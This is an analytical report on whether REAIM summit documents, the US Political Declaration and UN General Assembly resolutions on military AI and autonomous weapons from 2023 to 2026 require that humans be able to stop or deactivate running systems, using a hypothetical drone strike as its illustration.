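# Halting military AI in the REAIM summit texts and UN General Assembly resolutions, 2023–2026

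## What it means to halt a military AI system, and how these texts are made

Since 2023, governments have endorsed three summit documents on military AI, and the United Nations General Assembly has adopted resolutions on it and on autonomous weapons. In the broad texts, governments call for human responsibility, oversight, judgement or control, but do not state that people must be able to stop a system that is already running.

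That holds for all three documents of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. It also holds for the General Assembly's 2024 and 2025 resolutions on military AI and its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. Wording on stopping does exist elsewhere. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, includes a passage on disengaging or deactivating systems, and deactivation has also come up in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

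Military AI is AI that armed forces use for any purpose. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), gives examples ranging from counter-piracy and border security to decision-support systems, which analyse information or recommend actions to a human who decides. The term is broader than autonomous weapons systems, which are weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Stopping means something different for each kind of system.

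### Acts of stopping

Suppose an army wants to destroy enemy fuel trucks. Software at headquarters analyses aerial video and proposes a stretch of road where the trucks are likely to pass. An officer agrees and launches twelve armed drones, which pick out and strike vehicles on that road without further human approval. After a few minutes, the drones start hitting milk tankers.

The officer might call off one attack by ordering the drone that is diving on a tanker to abort, while the other eleven carry on. This requires a working radio link to that drone and somebody who notices the mistake within seconds.

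Or the officer might suspend the whole group, so that every drone breaks off and circles or flies home. The army loses the mission, at least for a while. The drones' designers must also have built in a safe response to the order, because an armed aircraft that loses power falls on whatever is below it.

The officer might also switch off the software that proposes targets. This needs no link to the drones and prevents further bad proposals, but it does not affect the twelve drones already in the air, which have their orders. Any other unit that relies on the same software also loses it.

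A stop provision is wording that requires or recommends that people be able to halt a military AI system. The usual verbs are "disengage", "deactivate", "abort" and "override". General human-control language asks for human responsibility, involvement, judgement or control without specifying what a person must be able to do.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on autonomous weapons, shows that governments can write stop provisions. Its glossary defines an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon as one that lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs. The directive also requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions. It repeats the department's 2020 AI principles, including the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that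 demonstrate unintended behavior".

The directive applies only to weapons, so most of its rules would not cover the targeting software in the drone case, although the 2020 principles concern the department's AI in general. The directive also does not require operator supervision for every autonomous weapon. Supervised systems can skip a special review by senior officials if they engage materiel targets (equipment, not people) to defend staffed bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Most other autonomous weapons that use lethal force must pass that review before development and again before fielding. These definitions may change, because in 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

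Under the same directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end it or get more input from the operator. In the drone case, a drone that strayed off the chosen road would break off on its own. This is a useful safeguard, but no person does the stopping, and it would not have saved the milk tankers, because they were on the chosen road at the intended time.

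### Approving beforehand, and retiring afterwards

The power to stop an attack is easily confused with the power to approve it. Specialists call a human who must consent before the weapon fires "in the loop", and one who watches and can step in "on the loop". Just Security illustrates both with the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision to engage or abort for each potential target.

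The power to approve an attack and the power to halt it can exist separately. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukrainian operators selected the final target groups for drones that struck airfields deep inside Russia. The drones could use AI to adjust their flight after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. People had approved those attacks, but a drone that has lost its link cannot receive an order to break off. The older "fire and forget" missile works in much the same way, and the US Department of Defense classes it as semi-autonomous because an operator picks the target before launch. With an operator-supervised air defence gun, nobody approves each shot, but the operator can stop the firing. A rule that a human must authorise every strike would therefore not, by itself, give anyone the means to halt one.

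Retirement is the other concept close to halting. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024), resolution 79/239, covers the whole life cycle of military AI, listing stages from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". In the A Coruña document, *Pathways to Action*, REAIM (2026) likewise recommends principles of responsible use from the earliest planning through "monitoring and decommissioning". Decommissioning the twelve drones means taking them out of service for good, perhaps years after the attack. The references to decommissioning are therefore not stop provisions, although a reader searching these texts for words about switching off will find them.

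### Endorsement, vote and consensus

The three kinds of text come about in different ways, which affects both what gets into them and what they are worth afterwards.

The Netherlands and South Korea began REAIM, a series of summits in which companies, academics and civil society take part alongside governments. Each state decides whether to endorse the outcome document, and a government that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it but cannot veto it. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 states that endorsed the latest one; the United States, China and Russia are not on the list. The documents are not legally binding, even on the endorsers, but they carry political weight because critics can hold a government to what it endorsed.

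All 193 UN members have a vote on General Assembly resolutions. Drafts on weapons go first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, and then to the full Assembly. Sponsors normally consult other delegations on the wording beforehand. *Drafting Resolutions*, a United Nations guide for students of its procedure, says that compromises sometimes leave the final language unclear.

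The United Nations estimates in *How Decisions are Made at the UN* that the Assembly adopts roughly 80 percent of its resolutions without a vote, but the recent ones on AI and weapons were contested. In December 2025 the Assembly passed resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and resolution 80/58 on military AI by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). The United States and Russia voted against both.

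Neither resolution obliges any state to do anything, because the Assembly makes recommendations under Article 10 of the UN Charter. A commission of the Institut de Droit International (1987), an association of international lawyers, concluded that the Assembly cannot enact binding rules between states but that its recommendations can contribute to the development of international law. A stop provision in a resolution would not force an army to fit its drones with a recall command, but it would give later treaty negotiators a phrase that most states had already accepted.

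The third route is through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva, a treaty with 128 parties. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts has led its work on autonomous weapons. The group's mandate for 2024 to 2026, which UNODA reproduces, was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The mandate left open whether that instrument would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair kept a rolling text, a draft that delegates review repeatedly. In UN practice, negotiators put disputed words in square brackets and try to remove the brackets at the next reading.

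Consensus matters more in the CCW than in the General Assembly. When talks on an Assembly draft fail, the sponsors can put it to a vote and win. The CCW has no such vote, so one government can hold up the rest on procedure as well as substance. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reported that the parties had to hold their November 2024 annual meeting in informal mode because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers' participation.

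A text agreed by the experts is not law. The CCW's parties would have to turn it into a protocol, which would bind the states that joined it, or into a political commitment. The group agreed on a text in September 2026, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Before the November conference, seven countries proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. At the conference, the parties settled for a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

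Of the three forums, the CCW is thus the hardest place to agree on a stop provision and the only one that could make it binding. Some governments prefer the Assembly because it does not need consensus and every state has a mission in New York. But Bruun and colleagues found that in 2025 most governments still regarded the CCW as the right forum for autonomous weapons. States could also negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

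### Preambles, operative paragraphs and verbs

An Assembly resolution is formally one long sentence. It opens with preambular paragraphs, which begin with words such as "Recalling" or "Mindful" and give reasons and context. The operative paragraphs follow, usually numbered, and state what the Assembly decides, requests or encourages. The United Nations drafting guide advises precise language in the operative part and allows some vagueness in the preamble.

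Where a phrase appears is therefore a clue to how much its supporters could get. In resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly refers to "human judgment and control over the use of force" only in the preamble. In resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the Assembly likewise stresses "the role of humans in the use of force" in the preamble.

The verbs in a resolution also differ in strength. In the UN guide, "requests" is the neutral choice, typically used to give the Secretary-General a task. "Calls upon" is stronger, "urges" is stronger still, and "demands" is the strongest and is rare. The guide does not rank "encourages", but in ordinary English it is a mild word, and it leaves a state free to do nothing. "Decides" is on a separate scale, because the Assembly uses it for matters it controls, such as agendas and meetings. In resolution 80/58 it decided to convene informal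 exchanges in Geneva, according to UNODA's record, and the UN then had to organise them. In resolution 80/57 it decided only to put autonomous weapons on its next agenda, and it used "calls upon" for the CCW's parties, whom it cannot command.

Strong wording does not give a resolution more legal force. In a press summary of a December 2025 resolution on nuclear weapons, the United Nations reported that the Assembly "demanded" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those with AI. The resolution itself may use another verb, since press summaries paraphrase. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, and the nuclear powers France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the nine against.

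REAIM documents have no formal preamble, but a similar check works. The recommendations in *Pathways to Action* all depend on an earlier line in which the endorsing states "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to act. Even where a recommendation uses a firm-looking verb such as "ensure" or "uphold", the states are only inviting action, which is much weaker than promising it.

### Four questions for each text

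With these differences in mind, the same four questions can sort the wording of any of the texts:

1. Does it name an act of stopping, such as disengaging, deactivating, aborting or overriding?
2. Who must be able to perform that act, and on which systems?
3. Where in the text does the wording stand, and with what verb?
4. Does any other wording presuppose that people can stop the system?

A phrase can be strong on one question and weak on another. A clause on deactivating weapons would name an act but leave out the targeting software at headquarters. A clause that doesn't say who acts, such as "systems should allow deactivation", would leave open whether the operator, the commander or the manufacturer has that power.

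Presupposition is the hardest to judge. The experts in Geneva agreed years ago that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. That does not presuppose a means of stopping a weapon, since a commander can be held responsible for a missile that nobody can recall. "Control" comes closer, but governments disagree about what it requires. Bruun and colleagues describe how some have argued that the law requires "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, and others that the human involvement required depends on the context of use. Two armies could therefore endorse the same text calling for human control and still disagree about the twelve drones. One could maintain that it controlled them when its officer chose the road and the type of target, while the other could answer that nobody controlled them once they were hitting milk tankers and no order could reach them.

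## The Hague, February 2023: the Call to Action and the Political Declaration

The Call to Action, the first REAIM document, came out of the first summit, which the Dutch foreign and defence ministries held in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023 with South Korea as co-host. The Dutch government counted about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities, think tanks and civil society groups. According to Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023), the summit grew out of a 2021 motion in which the Dutch parliament called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. Unlike the proposed treaty, the Call to Action that governments endorsed covered every military use of AI and had no legal force.

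Accounts differ on how many governments endorsed the Call to Action. Dutch News and Courthouse News both reported 60 countries on the closing day. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, gives 57 and cites a Dutch government list dated 21 February, five days after the summit. A dated official list is better evidence than a closing-day total, and 60 was probably rounded, so 57 is the better figure for that date. Others may have joined later, since the last paragraph invites "all stakeholders worldwide" to do so.

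The United States, China, France and the United Kingdom endorsed the Call to Action. Russia, the other permanent member of the Security Council, was not invited. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa are not on the list of endorsers. Courthouse News counted 20 countries that had attended but not signed by the closing day, for reasons that were unclear at the time. China did not support the Seoul document of 2024, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, and is not on the 2026 list, so the Call to Action is the only REAIM document it has endorsed.

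### What the 25 paragraphs ask for

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* has a short opening and 25 numbered paragraphs, none of which mentions any act of stopping. The only related word is "deleted", in paragraph 10, which is about handling data lawfully. The document also omits decommissioning, which appears in resolution 79/239 and the A Coruña document. Paragraph 11 refers only to the "development, deployment and use" of military AI.

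Paragraph 6 contains the firmest promise about people. The governments note that AI can influence decisions and promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". This fits decision-support systems well. If software proposes a stretch of road and an officer accepts it, the officer cannot blame the software for the result. But the promise only covers who answers for a decision, and an officer can answer for an attack that burned milk tankers even if nobody could have called the drones back.

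Paragraph 12 comes closer to a means of stopping, as the governments reiterate the importance of "appropriate safeguards and human oversight of the use of AI systems". A recall command would be a safeguard, and an operator who can use it would be exercising oversight. Arguably, so would an officer who can only watch the drones on a screen, or a staff lawyer who reviews the recordings a week later. The paragraph doesn't specify which of these people a government needs, or for which systems.

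It also ends with the qualification "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". A cautious defence ministry could read this as a warning that an operator with four seconds to spot a milk tanker is a poor safeguard, and that the drones need another, such as a smaller search area. But a less cautious ministry could take it as permission to expect less of the operator when fighting is fast. Courthouse News called the phrase a caveat and compared it with a remark by Jörg Vollmer, a retired German general, who told the summit that a human always has to make the decision, and then added that "there are exceptions".

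Armies want AI partly for the speed that strains human oversight. Kajsa Ollongren, then the Dutch defence minister and one of the summit's hosts, praised AI for allowing "faster, better-informed decisions", as the Government of the Netherlands reported. In paragraph 8, the governments recognise that failing to adopt AI in time "may result in a military disadvantage", while adopting it too early, without enough research and testing, may cause inadvertent harm. Their remedy is to exchange lessons about reducing risk. An army worried about falling behind has some reason to resist a requirement that costs money or slows deployment, and it can cite paragraph 8 in support.

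It is nevertheless easy to argue for a stop provision from what the governments admit in the document. In the opening, they list worries about unreliable systems, unclear liability and "the risk of unintended escalation within the spectrum of armed force". They add that they cannot yet foresee many of the risks, and in paragraph 3 they say that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend and anticipate" what military AI will bring. Testing before use mostly catches the failures that testers thought to look for, so somebody has to notice the others while the system is running and be able to halt it. The governments responded instead with risk assessment (paragraph 7), research and training. Under paragraph 13, military personnel should understand a system's characteristics and limits, including biases in its data. This would help an operator recognise that the drones had confused milk with fuel,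 but it would be of limited use if the operator had no way to stop them.

The paragraphs on responsibility and oversight come before the heading "Our call to action", which follows paragraph 16. They sit among statements of shared views, seven of which open with "We recognise". The nine paragraphs after the heading contain most of the concrete requests, but none of these is about human control, so a defence ministry could do everything in them and still buy drones that nobody can recall. The governments invite states to write national strategies, build up knowledge and share good practices, and they call on companies to promote responsible use. In paragraph 19, they invite states to develop national principles without specifying what should be in them. In paragraph 21, they support research on "human machine teaming", a field that could include how operators interrupt a system.

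### The Political Declaration of the same week

The US State Department published its own text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), on 16 February, the day the summit closed. It set out "best practices" for states that chose to endorse it. Courthouse News reported that Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, presented it in The Hague as "the spirit of the summit coming to life".

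Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* contains all twelve points of the Political Declaration. Under the eleventh, states should "design and engineer" military AI so that it has "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This wording follows the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles almost word for word, and the *American Journal of International Law* article describes the whole declaration as an international version of existing Pentagon and NATO texts.

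The clause answers the first of the four questions because it names two acts of stopping. Its scope is also broad. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that "military AI capabilities" include decision-support systems, intelligence software and even payroll and recruitment tools. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the declaration. In the drone case, the clause would apply to the targeting software at headquarters as well as to the twelve drones.

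The clause is less clear about who must be able to stop the system. Grammatically, the ability belongs to the military AI itself, so the wording would cover a drone that detects its own error and breaks off as well as one that a person can order home. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is clearer, because its definition of operator-supervised weapons gives the operator the ability to end an engagement. Steene and Jenks's example of a suitable safeguard is automatic. Some space rockets carry AI-enabled systems that monitor the flight and trigger self-destruction much faster than a person at a console could. This is a sensible way to stop a stray rocket, but accepting it as a safeguard means that a government could follow the declaration without giving any human the power to halt anything. The clause therefore meets the definition of a stop provision only if it is read as giving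 people the power to deactivate.

The phrase "unintended behavior" also limits the clause. It covers drones that attack milk tankers after mistaking them for fuel trucks, since their designers did not intend this. But if drones are correctly attacking fuel trucks when a ceasefire takes effect, the army still needs to stop them, and the clause does not apply because they are doing what their designers intended. A recall command built for malfunctions would usually work in that case too.

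### What changed by November

No other state publicly joined the February text. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, considered this the text's main failing because the United States was largely speaking alone. After February, American diplomats negotiated a revised version with other governments. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) dates that version to 9 November.

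The revised *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, in the official copy from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, has the stopping clause in paragraph J, the last of the measures. States should now "implement appropriate safeguards to mitigate risks of failures". The two safeguards mentioned are the ability to spot and prevent unintended consequences and the ability to respond when a system in use behaves in unintended ways, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems".

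So the November text turned a design requirement into an example. In it, the ability to respond is one possible safeguard, and deactivation is one possible response. Under the February wording, a drone with no means of disengaging would have fallen short, however well its makers had tested it. Under the November wording, a government could argue that some other safeguard was appropriate for that drone, perhaps a strict limit on where it may fly. Any endorsing state could make this argument, though it would be awkward to make about an armed system, because disengaging and deactivating are the only responses that paragraph J names.

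Other changes also bear on the human role:

| | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The list | Twelve "best practices" | Ten "measures" |
| When states should apply it | "development, deployment, and use" | "development, deployment, or use" |
| Stopping a system | An ability to "design and engineer" into military AI | One example of how to respond to unintended behaviour |
| Care by personnel | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No mention of human judgement |
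| Nuclear weapons | "human control and involvement" in critical actions | No mention |

The drafters cut the list from twelve points to ten by dropping the nuclear point and moving the one on continued discussions into a set of commitments at the end. Depp says they dropped the nuclear point because many signatories feared that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise them. According to Depp, most of the other changes came from haggling over single words and were either improvements or "exceedingly minor". One improvement is that paragraph G now calls for states to train personnel against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without thinking. An operator with that habit may never stop the system, so the training also has some value for halting.

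Depp's verdict is too generous to paragraph J, which Depp does not discuss. The change from a required ability to an illustration is larger than the change from "deliberate" to "proactive" steps against bias, which is one of Depp's examples. Steene and Jenks comment only on the November wording, so they don't explain the change either. They describe the paragraph as covering safeguards at any stage of a system's life, including design, and think the safeguards should be stricter when the possible consequences of failure are more serious. A recruitment tool and an armed drone don't need the same off switch, and the looser wording allows for that difference. The drafters could also have allowed for it by keeping the February requirement for systems that can kill people and relaxing it for the rest.

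In the Call to Action, governments asked for human oversight but did not mention stopping AI systems. When the United States and its partners revised the Political Declaration in November, by contrast, they kept a mention of stopping and removed two of the phrases on human judgement and control. They retained the principle that armed forces should use AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control", and paragraph C still provides for senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems.

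The revised declaration also commits its endorsers to more than the Call to Action does. Each measure uses "should", but the endorsing states then say they "will" implement the measures and release appropriate information about how they are doing so. The declaration is not legally binding, and Steene and Jenks stress that it adds no obligations under international law. A critic could still hold an endorsing government to paragraph J and ask how its drones respond when they go wrong, whereas the Call to Action offers only the word "safeguards" to cite.

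### Who endorsed the declaration, and where it stands now

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. Later that month the U.S. State Department named 45 governments alongside the United States, and *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) put the total at 47 on 22 November. The total had reached 54 by the first plenary meeting of endorsing states on 19 and 20 March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

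The 45 governments include both REAIM hosts, the Netherlands and South Korea, so neither can have objected in principle to mentioning deactivation. China and Russia are not among the 45, and Depp noted in March 2024 that India, Pakistan and Israel had not signed either. These absences are weak evidence of views on paragraph J, since a government could have stayed away simply because the declaration was an American project, or because it wanted a treaty.

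The plenary drew 161 participants from 60 countries, who planned three working groups under Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. Just Security reported before the A Coruña summit of February 2026 that "the process stopped" with the change of administration in Washington in 2025. It did not report that any government had withdrawn its endorsement. The Political Declaration therefore still stands as a political commitment, but the country that wrote it no longer promotes it. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and makes "any lawful use" the only limit on military AI. That standard would require an off switch only if some existing law did.

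### Criticism at the time

Critics attacked both texts in February 2023, mainly because neither was a treaty. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told Courthouse News that the Call to Action had no enforcement mechanism. Dorsey also thought it added "extra language that further obscures a way toward a legally binding instrument". An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the American declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", according to the *American Journal of International Law* article. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was milder in its criticism of the declaration.

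Dorsey also asked how anyone could assign legal accountability to a machine. Paragraph 6 of the Call to Action partly addresses this by keeping accountability with humans, but it doesn't identify which human is accountable when the officer chose the road, a company wrote the software and nobody could reach the drones.

The organisers expected further work to follow the Call to Action, which commits its endorsers to "continuing the global dialogue". Wopke Hoekstra, the Dutch foreign minister, said that the summit had established how urgent the subject was and that "we now need to take further steps". He promised that the Netherlands would keep working for international agreements, and the summit announced a Global Commission to clarify definitions and set out conditions for governing military AI. Some experts at the summit doubted that a treaty was the best tool. Lauren Sanders of the University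 of Queensland pointed out that AI changes quickly while treaties are hard to update, and that the same technology can have civilian and military uses.

The Call to Action was a successful start to a discussion, since both the United States and China endorsed it. It is less clear whether it also delayed a treaty, as Dorsey feared. The CCW's parties still had no treaty on autonomous weapons in November 2026, but the consensus rule had already limited the Geneva talks to modest results for years before the Hague summit.

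## The General Assembly's first resolutions on autonomous weapons, 2023–2024

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, ten months after the summit in The Hague, and a second one a year later. Both deal with weapons, so the targeting software at headquarters in the drone case falls largely outside them. Their subject is narrower than that of the Call to Action, but they are no more specific about what an operator must be able to do. The Assembly instead asked governments for their views, and at least twenty states answered in 2024 that an autonomous weapon should allow for interruption or deactivation. One of them was Russia, which voted against both resolutions.

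### Why Austria and its partners went to New York

Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, but by 2023 they still had not agreed on a definition. At their May 2023 session, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, the United States and six other states proposed draft articles based on existing law. The diplomats settled for four sets of non-binding conclusions instead of adopting these articles or the proposals from other states and their own chair.

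Supporters of a treaty had meanwhile begun to work through the Assembly, where seventy states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons in October 2022. In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026. On 5 October he repeated the call with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), as Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) recounts. Less than four weeks later, the First Committee approved Austria's draft resolution.

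Several governments explained their reasons in 2024, in submissions that the UN General Assembly published in document A/79/88. Mexico, which promoted the resolution, wrote that different forums had fragmented the discussion and that the Assembly had almost universal membership. New Zealand pointed out that the CCW then had 126 parties, most of them in the global North. Egypt called progress in Geneva "quite minimal" and blamed states that resisted any rules because they believed they could keep a permanent lead in these weapons. Fiji wanted a forum that could "aim higher, move faster" and include countries outside the CCW.

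Other governments saw a threat to the Geneva talks. Russia considered it counterproductive to move the subject elsewhere, and China warned that a hasty switch could "reverse the results and consensus achieved over the years". India objected to parallel mandates and sets of rules. These are reasonable procedural worries, but they also suit any government that prefers a forum where it can block the outcome.

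The drafters partly met the objection. In the first operative paragraph of resolution 78/241, the UN General Assembly stresses the urgent need to address the challenges of autonomous weapons "in particular through" the Group of Governmental Experts. Austria and its partners were putting pressure on the group's talks in Geneva and were not yet trying to replace them.

### Resolution 78/241

Costa Rica belonged to the core group behind the resolution, and the co-sponsors included Bulgaria, Germany, Italy, Mexico and Sierra Leone. The Assembly adopted it on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Human Rights Watch (2024) called it the first General Assembly resolution on "killer robots".

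Belarus, India, Mali and Russia cast the four votes against, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. China, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye were among those that abstained, while France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted in favour. Another 26 members did not vote, but this is poor evidence that they opposed the resolution, since one of them, Sierra Leone, had co-sponsored it.

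The operative paragraphs after the first are procedural. The Assembly requests the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and report back. It also requests him to invite views from international organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, and it puts autonomous weapons on the agenda for the following year.

The resolution does not mention any act of stopping. It also does not mention human control, judgement, oversight or responsibility, so it is vaguer about the role of people than the Call to Action, whose endorsers promised to work to keep humans responsible. The closest wording is "the role of humans in the use of force", in the second operative paragraph.

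The operative part of a resolution normally carries more weight than the preamble, but here the wording has little force because the paragraph only "requests" the Secretary-General to seek views on topics that include the role of humans. An army could give humans no role without contravening it. When the Assembly moved the same phrase to the preamble two years later, in resolution 80/57, it at least stressed that role.

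The resolution also contains nothing that presupposes a means of stopping the weapons. In the preamble, the Assembly expresses concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups. All of these could happen even if the weapons responded to every recall order. The drones that mistake milk for fuel are covered, if anywhere, by the general mention of "humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical" concerns.

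Delegates had been more direct in debate. Egypt told the First Committee that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The Assembly adopted no such statement. Resolutions that ask for opinions do not usually settle the question at issue, so it would be unfair to call the omission a defeat for stop provisions.

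### What governments asked for

The answers came out on 6 August 2024 in a report of 179 pages. Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, put the number of contributors at 73 states and 33 civil society organisations. Some of the states were far more specific than anything in the Call to Action or the Political Declaration:

| State | What should be possible | Who or what would do it |
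|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Intervening, interrupting and deactivating during all stages of use | A human user |
| Philippines | Deactivating, aborting, terminating or interrupting as needed | Humans, as part of "meaningful human control" |
| Mexico | Stopping and deactivating during operation | Humans, through constant monitoring |
| Luxembourg | A "kill switch" for a weapon acting against its users' will | The commander, and perhaps the operator |
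| Russia | Partial or complete deactivation | An operator or a higher-level control system |
| Germany and Japan | Self-destruction or self-deactivation | The weapon itself |

Pakistan's wording is the most complete. Pakistan wanted a new CCW protocol, binding on the states that joined it, to require provisions "for a human user to intervene, interrupt and deactivate the system". This specifies the actions and who must be able to take them. The requirement would also be demanding because it applies "during all stages of use", so a drone that continues to its target after losing its radio link would not comply.

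The Philippines defined meaningful human control to include the ability to stop a weapon, change its mission and limit its targets. Under this definition, any call for meaningful human control includes a demand that people be able to stop the weapon. Costa Rica similarly wanted people to be able to deactivate a weapon "when necessary". Both were among fourteen countries that submitted a summary of their draft CCW protocol, which included measures to ensure "human oversight, intervention and deactivation".

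Mexico asked that people be able to stop a weapon while it is operating. It also asked states to ban any autonomous weapon that lacks a "mechanism to cancel or suspend an attack" when it becomes clear that the target is not military. The second request applies directly to the milk tankers. It does not specify whether the drone or the officer should cancel the attack, but the first request would require that the officer be able to.

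Luxembourg's condition for using a kill switch resembles the "unintended behavior" in the Political Declaration, but it covers a weapon that acts "contrary to the will of the operator or commander", and a commander's will can change after launch. The wording would arguably cover drones that are working as designed when a ceasefire takes effect, although Luxembourg says the switch is meant to prevent violations of international law.

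Ireland wanted humans to exert full control over autonomous weapons, "retaining the ability to intervene, interrupt and deactivate them throughout their life cycles". Italy wanted to make "deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms" mandatory. But Italy would also have exempted a weapon from a ban if an operator kept the final decision on whether to apply force to a target the system had selected. That condition covers only the power to approve an attack, so the power to halt one would have to come from Italy's list of regulations.

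In its submission, Russia welcomed the adoption of a resolution it had voted against. It rejected the concept of meaningful human control, new limits on autonomous weapons, and even discussion of "rules of conduct". Yet it also wrote that humans should have control over these weapons, and that the control loop should allow for intervention to change how a weapon operates, including "to partially or completely deactivate" it. It listed "emergency termination of a combat mission at the operator's command" among the ways to reduce risk.

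But Russia said that the intervention could come from an "upper-level control system", which need not be a person, and that each state should be free to choose its own forms of control. It was therefore describing good engineering and did not want an international rule about it. Still, its votes in the Assembly do not show that it opposed off switches.

The ICRC sent its own submission, and Kiribati quoted and endorsed two of the ICRC's proposed bans. One would prohibit any autonomous weapon that does not allow its user to "understand, predict and explain" how it will function and to "predict and limit the effects". The other would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Neither ban depends on whether a weapon has an off switch. A recall command can limit a weapon's effects, but so can a small search area or a short flight time. The ICRC also wanted restrictions on autonomous weapons,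 which it called for in its joint appeal with Guterres.

### Governments that resisted or left stopping out

Israel rejected the premise of the discussion, writing that "there is no requirement under international law that refers to human control" in the use of weapons. In its view, control is one of several things that may help an army obey the law in some circumstances, but is not an end in itself. This view gives a government no reason to accept a rule about deactivation, which is a more specific form of control.

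South Korea, the co-host of REAIM, came close to the same position. It stated that "a degree of human involvement is not necessarily a requirement" for complying with the laws of war, and that whether it is required depends on the case. It did support a responsible human chain of command, training and safeguards such as data protection. South Korea had also endorsed the Political Declaration, which lists the ability to deactivate systems that do not behave as intended as an example of a safeguard. The two positions are compatible because that example does not commit a government to human involvement in every case.

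Finland supported new rules but added a technical reservation in a footnote. It wrote that meaningful human involvement "does not always require constant human-machine connection", if the army has ensured compliance with the law in another way. This is the most practical objection to Pakistan's clause, because enemy jamming can cut the link to a drone at any time, and an underwater vehicle may have no link for most of its mission. Finland would accept such a weapon if it had a limited task, area and time and behaved predictably, while Pakistan would accept it only if somebody could still reach it.

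Austria, which had led the resolution, wanted users to understand the weapon, assess the setting and, where necessary, limit the duration, area, number of engagements and types of target. Its account of human control did not mention deactivation. France emphasised a precise mission framework, monitoring during deployment and human approval of major changes to the mission. The Netherlands suggested limits on targets, time and space, as well as a clear interface, testing, legal reviews and operator training. None of the three governments asked for an abort button in these accounts, though an operator under any of their schemes might well have one.

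The three lists all emphasize decisions made before launch. One likely reason is that governments could repeat measures they had already agreed on without reopening an argument. India's submission reproduces the list that the Geneva group agreed by consensus in 2023, which says that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale, and train its operators, but does not include interruption.

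Germany and Japan did mention deactivation, but only by the weapon itself. Germany wanted self-destruction and self-deactivation to keep a weapon "within the permitted parameters". This would not have saved the milk tankers, and neither would the Pentagon's similar rule on time and area. Germany also wrote that humans must be continuously able to control their weapons, which suggests a recall command but does not specify one.

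### What Guterres made of the answers

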